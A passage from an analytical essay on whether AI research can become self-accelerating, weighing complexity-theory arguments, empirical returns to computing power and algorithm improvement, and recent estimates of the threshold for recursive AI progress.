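The ceiling exists only because each generation has the same fixed amount of time and computing and starts its design from nothing. Suppose work accumulates, so that an AI at level N does N units of work a day and reaching level N takes N² units in total. Going from level 10 to 11 takes 21 units, or about two days, and going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, also about two days. Intelligence rises by about half a level a day without limit, which is the Jones law with an r of 0.5. Naam is still right that an N² problem produces no runaway growth, but intelligence keeps rising after it has doubled.

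In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern similarly objects to the fixed budget, because an AI that needs more computing for its next improvement can try to get more. Gwern also quotes a follow-up essay in which Naam considers exponential difficulty. If each extra unit of intelligence takes e (about 2.7) times as much work as the one before, an AI at level 20 does twice as much work per day as one at level 10, but its next step takes 22,000 times as much work, so growth almost stops even if the AI can obtain much more computing.

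Naam's other example is Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Yet the doubling time of computing power stayed roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even steady progress in semiconductors required ever more research effort. But engineers did most of Intel's thinking, and they didn't think twice as fast each time chip speed doubled. The example is therefore weaker evidence about a laboratory whose researchers are programs.

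Philosophers have continued the dispute. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that those who expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than people rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Hertling (2014) disagreed with Naam in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because both depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

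### Ten times the computing for each step

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for this kind of return in five fields. They found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time computing power rose tenfold.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance explained by computing | Data points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
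| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Chess programs face exponential growth, as SAT solvers do. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to evaluate, and one that looks six moves ahead has a million. Weather models face only polynomial growth, since doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. Yet forecasts also improved by only about a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing.

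The percentages in the table overstate what computing achieved on its own. Programs improved over the same years as machines, so comparing performance with computing power attributes some of the gains from better programs to the machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing does cause the gains, because engineers test this directly, for example by letting a forecast run for two hours instead of one. But they also cite a test in which a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. The supercomputer Deep Blue needed far more computing to reach that level several years later.

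The protein and oil results are weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to estimate their computing use. The oil result comes from one company, BP, after the researchers dropped three others for poor or scarce data. BP's success rate with a fixed amount of computing was falling by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Its computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would add only 10 points a year. The Jones law allows for research to get harder in the same way.

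### How the scale changes the answer

Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. Ten times the computing adds 242 points to a chess program's rating, which quadruples this ratio, the program's odds. The same results can therefore be described as steady rating gains from exponentially more computing, or as odds that grow as computing to the power 0.6, with no sign of a slowdown.

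Gwern uses chess to argue that small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Komodo's rating was only 17 percent higher, but the rating formula gives it an expected score of 94 percent per game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8 percent of the time. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, the rating gap corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing.

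A small advantage in skill matters most in a contest. A trading firm that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals may take most of the profit. A laboratory looking for a cancer drug gains less from being slightly ahead of other laboratories, because their falling behind doesn't make the disease easier to cure. Gwern's chess example shows that small differences in skill can decide who wins, but it doesn't show how fast knowledge grows.

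On other scales, it is unclear from the data which kind of growth took place. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing changes performance by a fixed percentage. The power laws explained 92 percent of the variation in three-day forecast errors, compared with 94 percent for equal steps. For Go, they explained 63 percent, compared with 49 percent for equal steps. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two kinds of fit use different units.

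The choice between equal steps and a power law matters for predictions. Three-day forecasts had an average error of 3 degrees Fahrenheit in 2017. Halving that error would take about 35,000 times as much computing if it falls in equal steps, and about 300 million times as much if it follows the power law. Equal steps would also bring the error to zero after about nine more tenfold increases in computing, which can't happen because no measurement of today's weather is perfect.

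### Does research have to solve the hardest cases?

Complexity theory seems to offer a firmer reason to expect small returns. Gwern breaks the argument into steps, all of which must hold, and thinks each is doubtful or false. According to the argument, intelligent agents mostly face problems that are NP-hard or worse, which can be solved only at small sizes. Even the best agent can therefore handle problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. This earns it only slightly greater rewards, and the long-run consequences are small.

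Complexity theory's best-known results concern exact answers to every instance of a problem. Researchers can choose which instances to work on, accept near-optimal answers or replace the question with an easier one. A program by Jussi Rintanen, for example, translated a satellite-planning problem into SAT with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. It found a plan without backtracking in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of people or AI.

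Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that stays hard even with more computing power. Biologists mostly wanted to know a protein's final shape, and the neural network AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes from known structures instead of simulating the physics exactly. It also used a lot of computing power. Thompson and colleagues have only five programs to compare, so they can't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of larger machines.

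High computational complexity is still a useful warning that a problem may be hard in practice. In the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a commenter argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it describes approximate answers to average cases. Sorting a list has low complexity and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics has no known fast method on ordinary computers and is hard in practice.

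Weather also shows that accepting an approximate answer doesn't always remove exponential growth. Small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially until they swamp the forecast. Each extra day of useful forecasting therefore requires starting measurements that are more accurate by some constant factor, however clever the forecaster. In such cases, Gwern suggests changing the goal from prediction to control. He quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, although nobody can yet control the weather, a farmer can control the conditions crops grow in by building a greenhouse.

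Human researchers face the same mathematical limits as machines. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in a passage Gwern quotes, a proof that P and NP differ would apply to both. But it would not show how much better a machine's methods could be than a person's imperfect ones.

### When research changes the method

For a fixed search method, more effort only extends the search, but research can also lower the exponential base. In the chess example, suppose a better program can safely ignore seven of the ten moves at each turn. By examining a million positions, it can look twelve moves ahead instead of six. The old program would need a machine a million times as fast to reach the same depth.

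In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI looked to human evolution for evidence on such changes. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the difference arose within a few million years of ordinary natural selection. He argued that people could not have evolved so quickly if each step up in intelligence had needed exponentially more selection or a vastly larger brain.

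Gwern's comparison of animals shows why it is hard to estimate a rate of return from biology. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern accepts that each extra neuron probably adds less, but points out that people have transformed the planet. But elephants have three times as many neurons as people, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. How a brain is organised must matter too.

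The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject since 2008, gives more weight to culture. People can copy each other's discoveries, so knowledge builds up over generations. Hanson also thinks that progress comes mostly from many small innovations by many people and firms, which would make it hard for one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else. His objection is mainly about who makes the gains, so returns could still be high for the whole economy even if no single laboratory captured them.

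### How typical are solvers?

SAT and MIP are narrow fields with decades of work behind them, so they may be a poor guide to research in general. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson offer a much broader comparison. They took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where a family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list, and searched more than 1,100 papers for improvements in the guaranteed running time.

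Progress was uneven. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent gained more than 1,000 percent a year. In many of the fastest-improving families, a polynomial-time method had replaced an exponential one. One example is finding the best way to arrange a search tree so that the most common look-ups are quick. The obvious method takes exponential time, but Donald Knuth published one in 1971 whose running time grows only with the square of the number of items.

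The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the input:

| Input size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

MIP solvers became about 22 percent faster a year on models that the old solvers could finish, and the Time Leap Challenge implies about 18 percent a year for SAT. Both rates fall within the range of Sherry and Thompson's medians. But Sherry and Thompson count only exact methods with better worst-case guarantees, and most solver progress came without better guarantees. The rise in the travelling-salesman record from 49 cities to 85,900 would barely show up in their data. Their measure can also overstate progress, because some methods for multiplying matrices have excellent guarantees but so much overhead that nobody seems to have built working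 versions.

A median is also a poor summary when so many families hardly improved and a few changed completely. A researcher who worked on search trees in 1970 and one who worked on a problem that already had the best possible algorithm would have seen very different returns from the same effort. Sherry and Thompson have no data on effort, so we can't estimate r from their survey.

The survey offers some evidence that other algorithms, like solvers, have become harder to improve. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families then known and discovered 23 new ones. Both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, and researchers may have found the easiest ideas first. They may also have moved to approximate methods, which the survey doesn't count.

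Researchers can leave a mature field and start a new one, so research as a whole may have higher returns than any field that economists follow for decades. But finding new fields also takes effort, and a record of famous algorithms leaves out the attempts that led nowhere.

### The threshold for self-sustaining AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure returns in AI research itself. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating when people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many tests.

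Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is r, except that effort includes computing as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year. They take the effect of efficiency on capability from the slope of ECI against training compute. Ten times the computing adds about 15 points, so one point takes roughly 15 percent more computing or 15 percent more efficient software. Here too, exponentially more computing brings steady gains on the chosen scale.

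With a return of 1, research effort must grow at least as fast as software efficiency, so each ECI point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit from AI was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the required 15 percent.

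That comparison is probably too favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up every part of research. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

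But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each point would have brought a gain of almost 17 percent, and AI research would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so the average may be a poor guide to the current rate.

The threshold also depends heavily on the rate of software improvement. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping the growth of research effort and the ECI slope the same.

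| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of large models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all AI software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all AI software) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, even an average of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is most useful for identifying which measurements laboratories would need to publish.

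### Better researchers and more researchers

An AI laboratory can get more thinking done by running more copies of a model or by building a better one. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI research labour as the number of copies multiplied by a measure of their quality. Estimates from 2023 of how well extra computing during use can replace extra training imply that a one-point ECI gain is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. If that rate held over the whole range, a 16-point gain would be worth 11 to 120 times as many copies.

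These figures allow another rough check on the threshold. Each point of capability should raise research effort by the value of a point multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For that increase to reach 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half, and at the lower estimate of a point's value it would have to exceed the entire budget. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the share. The 2023 estimates also describe much weaker systems, and they may not hold for discoveries that no number of weaker researchers could make.

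Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs in 2026 provide a little direct evidence on unsolved mathematics. AI systems solved 2 of 68 open problems on a fixed budget and a reported 5 across all attempts, at a far higher total cost. This is consistent with each further solution costing much more than the last, as when a solver works through ever harder instances. But three extra solutions are too few to estimate a growth rate, and the total may combine systems and methods of different quality. Running several generations of models on the same problems with the same budget would separate the benefit of better systems from that of more attempts.

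Like SAT, these problems suit AI because their answers can be checked. Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Extra copies of the older models might not have matched that gain in quality. The comparison doesn't show how much faster a whole project would go, since a good decision may save an hour or a year.

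### When experiments are the limit

Better ideas speed up research only as far as people or machines can test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

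If a laboratory divides its budget well, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input would help. If thinking takes a third of the budget, 1 percent more thinking raises total research effort by a third of a percent. If that share stayed at a third as thinking increased, a thousand times as much thinking would raise research effort only tenfold. The true figure is higher if good reasoning can replace many experiments and lower if it can't. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite tried to measure this from changes in prices and wages, without a clear result.

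Some software improvements also work only on large machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. So a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might find better training methods that it can't fully use.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half of the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The whole process becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, because the other step still needs as much computing as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to test, after which further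 gains depend on progress on the rest.

A direct test would give some research teams more people or AI systems, some more computing power, and some both, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress in each case.
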